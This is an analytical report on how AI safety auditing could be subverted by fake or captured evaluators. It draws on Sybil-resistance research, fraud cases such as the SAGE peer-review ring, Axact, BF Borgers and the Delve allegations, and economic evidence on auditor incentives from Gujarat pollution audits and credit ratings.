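A deposit costs honest evaluators less because they get it back. If the registrar holds $100,000 for a year and money earns 5% interest, an honest evaluator loses $5,000. If the registrar has a 25% chance of exposing a fake and keeping its deposit, Marlow expects to lose another $25,000. The total of $30,000 exceeds the break-even cost. But if the chance of exposure is only 10%, the expected cost of a fake falls to $15,000 and the attack is profitable. A deposit therefore deters fakes only if investigation is likely enough to expose them, and it requires a trusted body to hold the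 money and decide who forfeits it.

A deposit proves that someone put money at risk for a name, but not whose money it was. It therefore takes away little privacy, but it also lets Marlow pay all fourteen deposits. The registrar should keep a deposit only when the name turns out to be false. Keeping deposits because evaluators' verdicts turn out to be wrong or unpopular creates different incentives.

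Another option is to make newcomers earn their place over time. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) observes that where people can easily create false identities, they can just as easily discard them without worrying about reputations or lawsuits. An evaluator who has spent two years building a reputation under one name has a reason to keep it.

Friedman and Resnick calculated how much a community loses by protecting itself this way. In their model, randomly paired players either cooperate or cheat in each round. Two cooperators gain 1 point each, a player who cheats a cooperator gains 2 while the cooperator loses 1, and two cheats gain nothing. If players cannot change their names, the others can punish a cheat in the next round. If they can change names freely, the cheat can return as a newcomer, so veterans must treat all newcomers badly to deter this. They proved that in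 a large community where people sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than this one. When a tenth of the players are replaced each round, the best average payoff is about 95% of what full cooperation would bring, and newcomers bear most of the loss.

For evaluators, the dues could be unpaid trial audits. If each newcomer had to do $40,000 worth of them, a fake would cost more than the $26,000 it is worth. But if all newcomers could audit the same model, Marlow would do the work once and rewrite it fourteen times, which would cost less than $3,000 per name plus the rewriting. So the registrar would have to give each newcomer a different model. Honest newcomers would still lose income while they wait, and they would need a lasting public record under one name, though it could be a pseudonym.

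### Company registration and ultimate owners

Registering a company proves that a legal entity exists and gives customers someone to complain to or sue. One person can own many companies, so registration doesn't prove that two companies have different owners. Registering is usually a small burden for a commercial firm but can be an obstacle for an informal group of volunteers. Public registers may also expose the names and addresses of the people involved.

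Douceur warned about relying on an authority to verify identities when it was not set up to do so. One storage network identified computers partly by their internet addresses, which a central body allocated. A proposed privacy feature for internet addresses then threatened to remove most of the protection this gave against fake identities, although the feature was designed for an unrelated purpose. A registrar of evaluators that relies on company numbers takes a similar risk, because a government could make companies cheaper to set up without thinking about auditors.

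Disclosure of ultimate owners goes further by requiring each company to name the people who own or control it at the end of any chain of holding companies. If Alder, Birch and Cedar all answered truthfully, a registrar who compared their answers would find the common owner.

This check fails if an owner lies or pays someone else to appear as the owner. Even if nobody lies, a rule that covers only people who hold more than a quarter of a company misses five partners who hold a fifth each. Marlow could also control an evaluator without owning any of it, by lending it money or providing most of its income. Many AI evaluators are non-profits, which have no shareholders to disclose. The nearest equivalents are the people who appoint the board and the donors the organisation depends on.

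Disclosing its owners takes almost no work for a small firm with two founders, but a firm with many investors has more to do, and its disclosure reveals the affairs of people who have no part in the audits. A registrar could keep the names confidential, but then customers would have to trust the registrar to compare them correctly.

The registrar can limit both the work and the loss of privacy by checking only some evaluators. Conitzer, in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* (2007), proposed asking for proof of identity only after the votes are in. Someone who voted under several names can prove only one of them, and the others are discarded. To ensure that no one gains from using extra names, the check must include at least two names from every group of votes that one party could have cast to its advantage. In a pool of 34 evaluators, the registrar could investigate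 just the three on the panel. A panel with two of Marlow's fakes would then lose at least one of them, provided the registrar could detect any false owners.

### Trust graphs

A trust graph maps who vouches for whom. It can help assess strangers because fake evaluators can vouch for each other freely but have more trouble getting honest members to vouch for them.

Whether this works depends on where the scoring starts. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no symmetric reputation rule can prevent a party from gaining through fakes, while some asymmetric rules can. A symmetric rule looks only at the pattern of recommendations and treats all names alike. An attacker can defeat it by building a copy of the honest network out of fakes, because the two networks then have the same pattern. An asymmetric rule can start from a few evaluators whom the registrar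 already trusts and give credit only to names connected to them.

Conitzer and Yokoo describe one way to reject fake evaluators based on their connections to trusted ones. If all of Marlow's fakes connect to the pool through its one accepted evaluator, the registrar can reject everyone behind that evaluator. If up to three dishonest members might conspire, the registrar rejects any name that three or fewer members could cut off from the trusted evaluators. It then repeats the check on the remaining names, because otherwise Marlow could use rejected fakes to make other names look better connected than they are.

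These methods assume that honest members are well connected to each other and that few of them vouch for fakes. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes research showing that attackers at the edge of a network can defeat several such methods. *MeritRank* (2022) reports that limiting how far credit spreads from trusted members restricts fakes but also makes the reputation scores less accurate.

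In a trust graph, an honest newcomer with few contacts looks much like a fake evaluator. A new team in Nairobi that no established evaluator has worked with might have to wait for introductions, while former employees of a leading AI company would get in easily. This could make the pool less independent, since evaluators are most likely to vouch for people who share their training, funders or former employers. The graph also reduces members' privacy, because they must tell whoever runs it who they know.

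### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential proves that its holder is a real person without revealing who the person is. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and neither the issuer nor the websites that accept the credential can trace the holder's activity from one website to another, even if they cooperate. The scheme relies on the fact that AI systems cannot pass as people offline or break modern encryption.

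An issuer can limit each person to one credential without knowing which credential belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with an envelope and a sheet of carbon paper. An applicant writes a pseudonym on a letter and seals it in the envelope with the carbon paper. The issuer checks her identity, confirms that she has not applied before, and signs the outside. The carbon paper transfers the signature to the letter, so she can later show a signed pseudonym that the issuer has never seen. Encryption can do the same electronically. The issuer could still guess which pseudonym is hers if she used it immediately, so she should wait a while.

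Such credentials suit large crowds of raters. A website that ranks chatbots could allow one account per credential, so a company with a thousand email addresses could no longer cast a thousand votes. The credentials could also help when AI agents act as evaluators. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use their credentials to vouch for their agents, so that a service could recognise that several agents belong to one person without learning who that person is.

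The limit is looser than it first appears because a person can get a credential from each issuer, and Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single one has too much power. If a pool accepted five issuers, three people could supply Marlow's 14 fakes. People can also sell or lend their credentials. If a service doesn't limit how often someone can use a credential, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then hand them over to AI systems. Expiry dates and repeated checks would make this harder but would also inconvenience honest users.

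Some honest users could not get a credential. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that around 850 million people have no official identity document, so a system based on government documents would exclude many of them at first. Users give up less privacy than with the other identity checks if the encryption works as intended, but people who do not trust it may still be afraid to speak freely.

The privacy of personhood credentials is a problem for professional auditors, because a customer wants to know Alder's name, employer and funders, and the credential hides all of these. Credentials are also issued to individuals rather than organisations, so fourteen employees of one audit firm would have fourteen valid ones. Holders could combine their credentials with other digital certificates, for example to prove a qualification without giving a name. A certificate that the holder has no ties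 to Marlow would be more useful, but someone would first have to investigate whether such ties exist.

### Separate people can have the same paymaster

Instead of inventing evaluators, Marlow could pay 14 real people to join the pool and approve its model. They would have their own companies, friends and personhood credentials, and Marlow could cover their deposits. They would pass every identity check because they really are 14 separate parties, but the chance of a dishonest majority would still be 36%.

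Bribing evaluators already in the pool would be more effective than adding fakes, because each bribe adds a dishonest evaluator and removes an honest one. Marlow needs 20 fakes to have an even chance of controlling a panel, but it could get the same chance by bribing 10 of the original 20 members. If it learns who is on the panel before they report, it needs to bribe only two of them. Since the verdict is worth $1 million to Marlow, it could offer each almost $500,000 and still profit. The registrar therefore has good reason to keep the panel's membership secret until the reports are in.

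Yokoo and colleagues describe false names as a very restricted form of collusion, in which one bidder plays all the conspirators. They also show that an auction rule can resist false names without resisting groups of real bidders who coordinate their bids, and vice versa.

Identity checks still make Marlow's task harder. One owner using 14 names has to keep only its own secret, while 14 real evaluators offered payment can refuse, ask for more money or talk to a journalist. But a registrar who confirms that the evaluators are 14 different people will not find evidence of such an arrangement, which would be in bank transfers, contracts and promises of future work.

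## Which fake or duplicated evaluators have been caught?

Investigators have found fake evaluators in academic publishing and fake accreditors in higher education. A US regulator has charged an audit firm with inventing records of its work. In 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies pass security audits, of mass-producing reports for auditors to sign. Delve denies it. An identity check would have helped in only some of these cases, because some of the evaluators were real.

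### Invented peer reviewers

In July 2014 the publisher SAGE retracted 60 articles from the *Journal of Vibration and Control* because it had evidence that a group had corrupted the journal's peer review. The journal's editor and SAGE had learned in 2013 that someone might be using "assumed and fabricated identities" in the journal's online submission system, and SAGE then investigated for 14 months. According to SAGE's news release, reproduced in infoDOCKET's *Academic Journals* (2014), the publisher strongly suspected Peter Chen, formerly of National Pingtung University of Education in Taiwan, and possibly others there.

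According to Physics Today's *Peer-review fraud cited in retraction of 60 academic papers* (2014), a group may have created as many as 130 email accounts to get favourable reviews for papers by Chen and his friends. Chen reviewed his own paper at least once. The journal had published the 60 retracted articles over four years.

Email accounts are free, so the journal was open to the attack that Douceur described. Checking that a reviewer existed might not have stopped it. If the group used a real researcher's name with a false email address, an editor who looked up the name would have found a genuine expert.

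SAGE retracted papers when it had evidence against at least one author or reviewer, a spokesperson told Retraction Watch (*Author in 2014 peer review ring loses 3 papers*, 2016). It did not have to show that the papers were wrong. Cheng-Wu Chen of National Kaohsiung Marine University was a named author on 21 of the 60 retracted papers, and later had three more retracted because of peer-review problems. A similar rule for AI audits would discard every report signed by a fake evaluator, including any correct ones. That seems sensible, because a customer could only find out which reports were correct by repeating the tests.

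### Fake universities with their own accreditors

Axact, an IT company in Karachi, sold diplomas from schools that did not exist. US prosecutors said it claimed links with about 350 fictitious high schools and universities, according to The Express Tribune. The prosecutors estimated that the scheme collected at least $140 million from tens of thousands of people, according to Inside Higher Ed.

The New York Times' *Tracking Axact's Websites* describes dummy accreditation bodies that Axact used to make its schools look more credible to applicants who checked. Axact also sold accreditation as an extra. It instructed its sales staff to persuade customers who had already paid for a diploma that the diploma needed further "accreditation" or "certifications".

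An applicant who checked a school with its accreditor could therefore be reassured by the company that had invented both. The same would happen if Marlow secretly owned both Alder and the body that recognises Alder as an auditor. To discover the fraud, the applicant needed a source outside the network, such as a government's list of recognised accreditors.

The New York Times published its investigation in May 2015. Former Axact employees identified roughly 50 of the sites, and the newspaper listed others that its own analysis linked to the company. US prosecutors later charged Umair Hamid, an Axact executive who had used the alias "Shah Khan". He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. In 2017 a judge sentenced him to 21 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $5.3 million, The Express Tribune reported. The forfeiture is less than 4% of what prosecutors say the scheme collected,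 although it applied only to Hamid and not to the company. WENR (2017), which covers international education, calls his sentence a rare instance of justice for the international operators of a diploma mill, and reports that experts believe more than 2,600 such mills exist worldwide.

### A real auditor with invented records

BF Borgers was a real US accounting firm whose clients included Trump Media. In May 2024 the US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), charged the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with deliberately failing to follow required audit standards. The charges covered work used in more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023. According to the SEC, the firm fabricated documents to make it look as if it had done the audits properly.

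The audit firm BF Borgers agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers himself $2 million, according to Reuters' *US SEC charges auditor BF Borgers* (2024). Both also accepted permanent suspensions from accounting work on SEC filings. They settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The firm's workload might have raised a concern, though an identity check would not have. King & Spalding's *SEC Ordered Permanent Suspensions and Civil Penalties of $14 Million* (2024) describes Borgers as the firm's only audit partner, and 1,500 filings in 30 months is an average of 50 a month. Some of these would have been quarterly reviews, which take less work than a full audit, and a partner has staff to help. Even so, the number of filings would have been a good reason to ask who was doing the work.

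Each of these companies had only one auditor, so the fraud did not make any company appear to have several audit opinions. But an investor who owned shares in ten BF Borgers clients might have thought that ten separate audits protected their money.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for audits, mostly audits of how they protect data. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded it in 2023 after dropping out of MIT, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

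Many US companies ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, the result of a voluntary security audit. The supplier describes its security measures, then an independent accounting firm designs tests, examines the evidence and writes the conclusions. Anyone who helps the supplier put the measures in place may not write those conclusions.

In December 2025 a few hundred Delve clients received an anonymous email claiming that Delve had exposed their audit reports in a publicly accessible spreadsheet and that the reports were fraudulent. People at several of the clients shared what they knew, and one of them published the results under a pseudonym the following March. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the company wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself and that the audit firms signed them without checking. These accusations come from one anonymous writer, not a court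 or regulator, but the writer published links to the leaked files, so others can check some of the claims.

DeepDelver found the same oddly worded sentence about security software in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the files. Another sentence, with a grammatical mistake, appeared in 492. When someone corrected a phrase in August 2025, the correction appeared in all the later reports and none of the earlier ones. A reader comparing two reports could easily miss these similarities, because logos and company names of different lengths pushed the same text onto different pages.

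Companies could innocently use the same descriptions of standard security measures, so the test results matter more. In 259 of the reports, the auditor was supposed to have tested whether the measures worked over about three months. DeepDelver found the same results in all 259. Each report stated that the auditor could not test four of the measures because nothing had happened that required their use. If that was true, no client had suffered a security incident, made significant changes to key staff or lost a customer. The fourth measure was holding cyber insurance, which an auditor could have tested by asking to see the policy.

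If each client independently had a 95% chance of losing no customers during those three months, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about 1 in 600,000. The statement almost certainly came from a template rather than 259 separate examinations.

That is not conclusive, because the files included unfinished drafts and test entries with "sdf" as the company name. An auditor could have replaced the template's results with real ones later. DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports that clients had made available, and says the text was identical apart from the auditor's digital signature. This comparison is probably the most important evidence in the post, and anyone with a client's leaked draft and final report can repeat it.

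### Were the auditors separate?

DeepDelver estimates that over six months, more than 99% of Delve's clients used one of two audit firms. Accorp handled SOC 2, and Gradient handled ISO 27001, an international security standard. A client with both certificates seemed to have passed checks by two independent firms.

According to DeepDelver, Accorp and Gradient are part of one operation. When DeepDelver asked Gradient about prices, one of its directors offered both audits for less than $2,000 in total. He said that the SOC 2 audit would go through Accorp and that one colleague would manage both. DeepDelver had already seen that colleague listed on Delve's platform as the auditor for both certificates.

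Other clues are weaker. DeepDelver found that the firms' US addresses included virtual offices, a mailbox service and a private home, but honest small firms use these too. One draft had a third audit firm's name on the cover and Accorp's licence number inside. This suggests that whoever prepared the draft treated the two firms as interchangeable, but it could also have been a mistake that someone corrected before the final version. A finished report by the third firm for another client had the right number.

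The evidence suggests that Accorp and Gradient worked closely together, but it does not establish that they have the same owner. They could instead have had a referral or subcontracting arrangement. DeepDelver did not publish the messages exchanged with Gradient, so readers cannot check that part of the evidence.

The post also describes how a company in Delve's position could mislead a competent auditor. DeepDelver believes that Prescient Assurance did its own tests for Lovable, a Delve client, but that Delve gave it the same system description and made-up meeting minutes as everyone else. If so, Prescient was a separate evaluator working from duplicated evidence.

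### Delve's response and what followed

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company conducts audits or issues reports. It says Delve collects evidence and provides a draft for customers to edit, then licensed auditors independently test the security measures and issue the final report. It also says customers may choose their own auditor. Delve attributes the similar wording to standard requirements and templates from the auditors, and says its pre-written meeting minutes are only starting points.

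If Accorp provided the template, that would explain why the same grammatical mistakes appear in hundreds of reports, but not why independent tests of 259 companies gave the same results, assuming the final reports match the drafts.

Delve made changes soon afterwards. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers and wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. He said Delve would remove audit firms that did not meet those standards, offer free repeat audits and stop any automation that interacted with auditors' work. He did not name the firms.

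Kaushik also wrote that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen data that included its audit spreadsheet, and used the data in a smear campaign that mixed fabricated claims with selective screenshots. His account implies that the spreadsheet was genuine but doesn't rule out that someone altered the files later. The attacker's motives have little bearing on whether the reports match.

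Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* reports that three clients, including Lovable, announced that they were moving to rival services. Another client, Scape, wrote in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* that its security measures were real and that the professional body for US accountants had peer-reviewed Accorp. Scape was still arranging a new independent review. According to Analytics Drift, no regulator had taken formal action against Delve as of 4 April 2026.

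### Signs that an outsider can check

Several of the signs in these cases have innocent explanations, so each is a reason to look further and not proof of fraud.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on different companies use the same wording | The auditor has a standard template | Whether the test results and mistakes also match |
| Two auditors share an address or contact person | They rent from the same office provider or refer clients to each other | Whether they share owners, staff or bank accounts |
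| One auditor signs an implausible number of reports | Assistants do most of the work | Who ran the tests, and how long they took |
| Every client passes | Clients fix their faults before the final report | Whether the auditor's records show any faults that clients had to fix |
| A draft exists before the auditor has seen any evidence | It is a blank form | Whether it already contains conclusions |

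Customers rarely notice such signs because they normally read one report about one supplier, and copying only becomes obvious when someone compares many reports. SAGE could search its journal's submission records, and DeepDelver had hundreds of leaked files. A regulator could make such comparisons possible by requiring auditors to file every report in one place, even if the public could not read them all.

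Clients know more than outsiders, but they may benefit from a false report. DeepDelver admits that the writer's own company accepted minutes of a board meeting that never took place. The writer also says Delve approved the company's compliance with US health-privacy law although a few of its laptops lacked disk encryption. The company won business with the help of a Delve web page that listed security measures the company did not have. It had little reason to complain until the leak put its reputation at risk.

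Copied wording will probably become a less reliable sign of duplication, because a language model can rewrite a report in seconds. Rewriting leaves the findings unchanged, so a checker would do better to compare which tests the auditors ran and which faults they found. A careful fraudster could vary those too, but would then have to invent results consistent with what others know about the product.

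### AI safety auditors

None of these cases involved one actor running several AI safety auditors. Delve's clients include AI companies, but the disputed audits were about data security and privacy, not what a model might do. The cases don't come from a systematic survey, so they don't rule out that someone has tried it.

Fake auditors would probably struggle to get access to an honest leading AI company today, because the field is small, the established evaluators know each other, and OpenAI vets each member of Transluce's team. This offers no protection if the AI company runs the fake auditors itself. The protection will also weaken as new audit firms enter the market and smaller AI companies hire auditors their customers have never heard of.

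Such a fraud could also be harder to detect than the earlier ones, because there would be fewer reports to compare. If Delve had produced only three reports, there would have been an 86% chance that none of the three clients had lost a customer, so no one would have found it suspicious that all three said so. With so few reports, a checker would need the auditors' original test records, including the times of the tests and the model's full responses, to see whether the three firms had each done the work.

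## Why do auditors shade their findings for the firms that hire them?

An audit firm can be genuine, run its own tests and still play down what it finds, as Alder does to keep Marlow's business. Economists have worked out when auditors give in to this temptation, and researchers have measured the effects in pollution audits and credit ratings.

### A supervisor who can stay silent

Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, modelled an organisation with an owner, an agent who does the work and a supervisor who watches the agent. The agent's output x depends on the conditions, θ (theta), and on effort, e:

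x = θ + e

Conditions are either good or bad. The agent knows which, but the owner sees only the output. In good conditions, the agent can therefore work less hard, produce only what a hard worker would in bad conditions, and blame the conditions. G is what the agent gains if the owner never learns that conditions were good.

The supervisor sometimes sees θ and sometimes sees nothing. A supervisor who has seen θ can prove it to the owner. The supervisor cannot forge this proof, but can hide it and claim to have seen nothing. That claim is sometimes true, so the owner cannot tell a dishonest supervisor from an unlucky one. The agent would pay up to G for silence, so the owner must offer the supervisor a reward s for the proof that is at least as large:

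s ≥ G

Tirole showed that the owner never does better by tolerating secret deals than by writing contracts that make them unprofitable. To prevent these deals, the owner still has to pay the reward or find a way to reduce G.

In an AI audit, the customer is the owner, Marlow is the agent and Alder is the supervisor. Alder's proof is the conversations in which the model complied with split requests. If Alder leaves them out of its report, the customer sees the same report as if Alder had searched and found nothing. The customer is also worse off than Tirole's owner, because Marlow hires Alder and no one pays Alder extra for finding a fault.

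Marlow could also pay Alder not to look for problems, before Alder has found any. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extended Tirole's model to an agent who pays the supervisor to stop looking. This is harder to expose afterwards, because an investigator who searched Alder's files would find few tests and no suppressed conversations.

### The condition for honesty

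Suppose Alder has found the weakness and must decide what to write. Let V be the value of keeping Marlow as a client, and R any reward for reporting the weakness. Let q be the chance of a back-check, and F the penalty if a back-check shows that Alder shaded its findings. Assume for now that a back-check always detects shading and never flags an honest auditor.

If Alder reports honestly, it gets R and loses the client. If it shades the report, it keeps V but expects to lose q·F. Honesty therefore pays if R is at least V − q·F, which is the same as:

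R + q·F ≥ V

Suppose there is no reward, V is $40,000 and F is $200,000. If the chance of a back-check is 0.1, the expected penalty is $20,000, so Alder is $20,000 better off shading its findings. If the chance rises to 0.25, the expected penalty is $50,000 and Alder is $10,000 better off being honest. The break-even point is q = 0.2.

V can reach 40 without any bribe, threat or promise from Marlow. Alder might make a profit of $10,000 a year from Marlow and hope to keep the work for five years. If a critical report would cut its chance of keeping the work from 90% to 10%, the report costs it an expected $40,000, which is 80% of $50,000. An evaluator that charges no fee also has a V if its research depends on continued access to the company's models.

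A penalty may also be larger than Alder can pay. If Alder owns only $100,000 and would go bankrupt if fined more, F is effectively 100, and the regulator has to check 40% of audits instead of 20%.

Marlow can also raise V. When q is 0.25, honesty leaves Alder only $10,000 better off, so hinting at a second contract worth $15,000 could change Alder's mind. Safeguards against such a client must meet Tirole's stricter test, which compares Alder's incentives with everything Marlow gains from Alder's silence. If a favourable verdict is worth $1 million to Marlow and the regulator checks a quarter of audits, F would have to be $4 million.

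### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air emissions and waste water. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms that filed false reports. But auditors, plants and the regulator all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for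 an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000. So some auditors were probably skipping measurements, which resembles the arrangement that Bac and Kucuksenel describe.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that qualified for these audits. The researchers chose 233 at random for a reformed system, and the other 240 continued as before. The reformed system had four parts:

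- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and each plant had to accept its auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but got no warning of a visit.
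- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges take readings at a sample of plants in the ordinary system, without telling the auditors. They could then compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

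| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants within the limit, auditors' share minus back-checkers' share | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, while the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants.

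Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when they worked under the reformed system, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The result also counts against a theory Duflo and colleagues cite, that auditors cannot psychologically stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If that fully explained the shading, changing the incentives should have made little difference.

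About six months after the last audit visits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than those in the ordinary group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's record of threatening to close plants or cut off their electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the average reduction also depends on a few extremely polluting plants in the ordinary group. Capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

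### What the experiment cannot separate

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the back-checks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed, and one of them could account for nearly all of the effect. In terms of the honesty condition, random assignment lowered V, because a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it, and the back-checks raised q.

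Duflo and colleagues think that higher fees, checks and random assignment depend on each other. Auditors who were paid more without checks could keep the extra money, or hand some back to the plant in exchange for future work. Without random assignment, auditors would have a reason to seem lenient even if they were checked. Randomly assigned auditors could not afford the measurements if the fee were too low. The researchers' cost estimates support the first point. An auditor who began to do the work properly spent about 26,000 rupees more per audit, but received only about 21,000 more than the ordinary price. Without checks, the average auditor would have earned more by taking the higher fee and inventing the readings.

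There is weaker evidence on two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, after falling during the first year. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the comparison is over time, so something else could have changed at the same moment. Auditors in the ordinary system also reported more accurately after an unexpected back-check, which suggests that checks matter even when the plant chooses and pays the auditor.

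The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300 by lowering pollution. They warn that the effect could fade over time, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### When borrowers began to pay for ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They once charged investors for ratings, but investors could easily share copies, and the agencies switched to charging borrowers at about the time cheap photocopying spread. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974, so for four years the two largest agencies rated many of the same bonds while one was paid by borrowers and the other by investors.

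Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P began charging borrowers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved a borrower roughly $51,000 a year in interest at the time. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The honesty condition predicts this pattern, because V is larger for those clients.

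But a higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reinterprets the same episode, finding that agencies paid by borrowers became relatively better and quicker at predicting default after the switch, and that their more optimistic ratings were associated with higher profits later. A borrower may share information with an agency it has hired that it would not give to other agencies. On this reading, S&P's earlier ratings were too low because it knew less.

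Both effects could be real, because a paying client can give a rating agency better information and also a reason to flatter. Studies of more recent ratings, cited by Duflo and colleagues, are evidence of the second effect. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than its business team, and that the gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia found that borrower-paid and investor-paid ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

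Charging investors instead would create a different bias, because an investor who already owns a bond doesn't want its rating to fall. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants who rated companies for a paying investor leaned towards that client's position, but less so when the company's other investors were sophisticated enough to scrutinise the rating. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that borrowers' choice of agency inflates ratings, but disputes that removing this incentive would be enough to make ratings accurate.

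### Shopping for a lenient auditor

A client can get a flattering report without influencing any auditor, by choosing among several. Suppose five honest auditors each have an independent 30% chance of missing the split requests. If Marlow picks one at random, it has a 30% chance of a clean report. If it asks all five for a preliminary opinion and then hires one that saw no problem, its chance rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The customer sees one sincere report and never learns about the other opinions. Asking all five gains Marlow nothing if they always miss the same faults. This is a rare case where correlated errors make a client's manipulation harder.

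Shopping also changes the auditors over time. If clients choose lenient firms, strict firms lose work and either soften or close. Duflo and colleagues found that Gujarat's ordinary system rewarded auditors for being known as lenient and for keeping prices low by skipping measurements. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a speaker who made a similar complaint about ratings and concluded that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". In some parts of the market, the speaker said, issuers gave the work to whichever agency demanded the smallest cushion against losses in return for its top rating.

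A client can shop for a favorable opinion only if auditors need its cooperation. Moody's and S&P rate almost all public US corporate bonds, even if the borrower refuses to pay for the rating, because they can work from published accounts. A company gains little by rejecting an agency that will publish its opinion anyway, and several studies found no clear sign of shopping for these ratings. But the issuer of a structured security, which bundles mortgages or other loans, can prevent an unwanted rating by withholding the details of the loans.

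### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

Many people in the rating business have argued that the incentive to favour the firms that hire them matters little, because an agency depends on its reputation. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* summarises the argument that investors' confidence is worth too much to an agency to risk for any single fee.

The honesty condition can include this. Let p be the chance that shading comes to light without a back-check, and L the business that the auditor would then lose elsewhere. Honesty pays if:

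R + q·F + p·L ≥ V

With V = 40, F = 200, q = 0.1 and no reward, the two formal incentives fall short by 20, or $20,000. If Alder's other clients are worth $500,000 to it and would all leave after a scandal, a 4% chance of exposure adds an expected loss of $20,000, which closes the gap. So concern for its reputation can keep a large auditor honest even when few people check its work.

But L is large only if the other clients want an honest auditor. If they want a lenient one, a reputation for shading findings could bring in business. And if exposure takes ten years, the people who shaded the report may have retired by then.

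*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tested whether competition strengthens or weakens this discipline. Moody's and S&P had long dominated corporate ratings when a third agency, Fitch, began to grow. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn compared how the two older agencies behaved when Fitch's share of an industry's ratings was large and when it was small.

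Where Fitch had a larger share of the industry, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings explained less of the variation in bond yields and were worse at predicting default. In one comparison, when Fitch's share was small, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was large.

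This was not an experiment, but two checks make it less likely that Fitch grew where default was already hard to predict. Company accounts predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch grew, and the result held when Becker and Milbourn used only the growth they could have forecast from Fitch's position in 1995. Ratings shopping is also an unlikely explanation, since Moody's and S&P rated these bonds anyway. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition probably made L smaller in the condition above, by reducing the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting.

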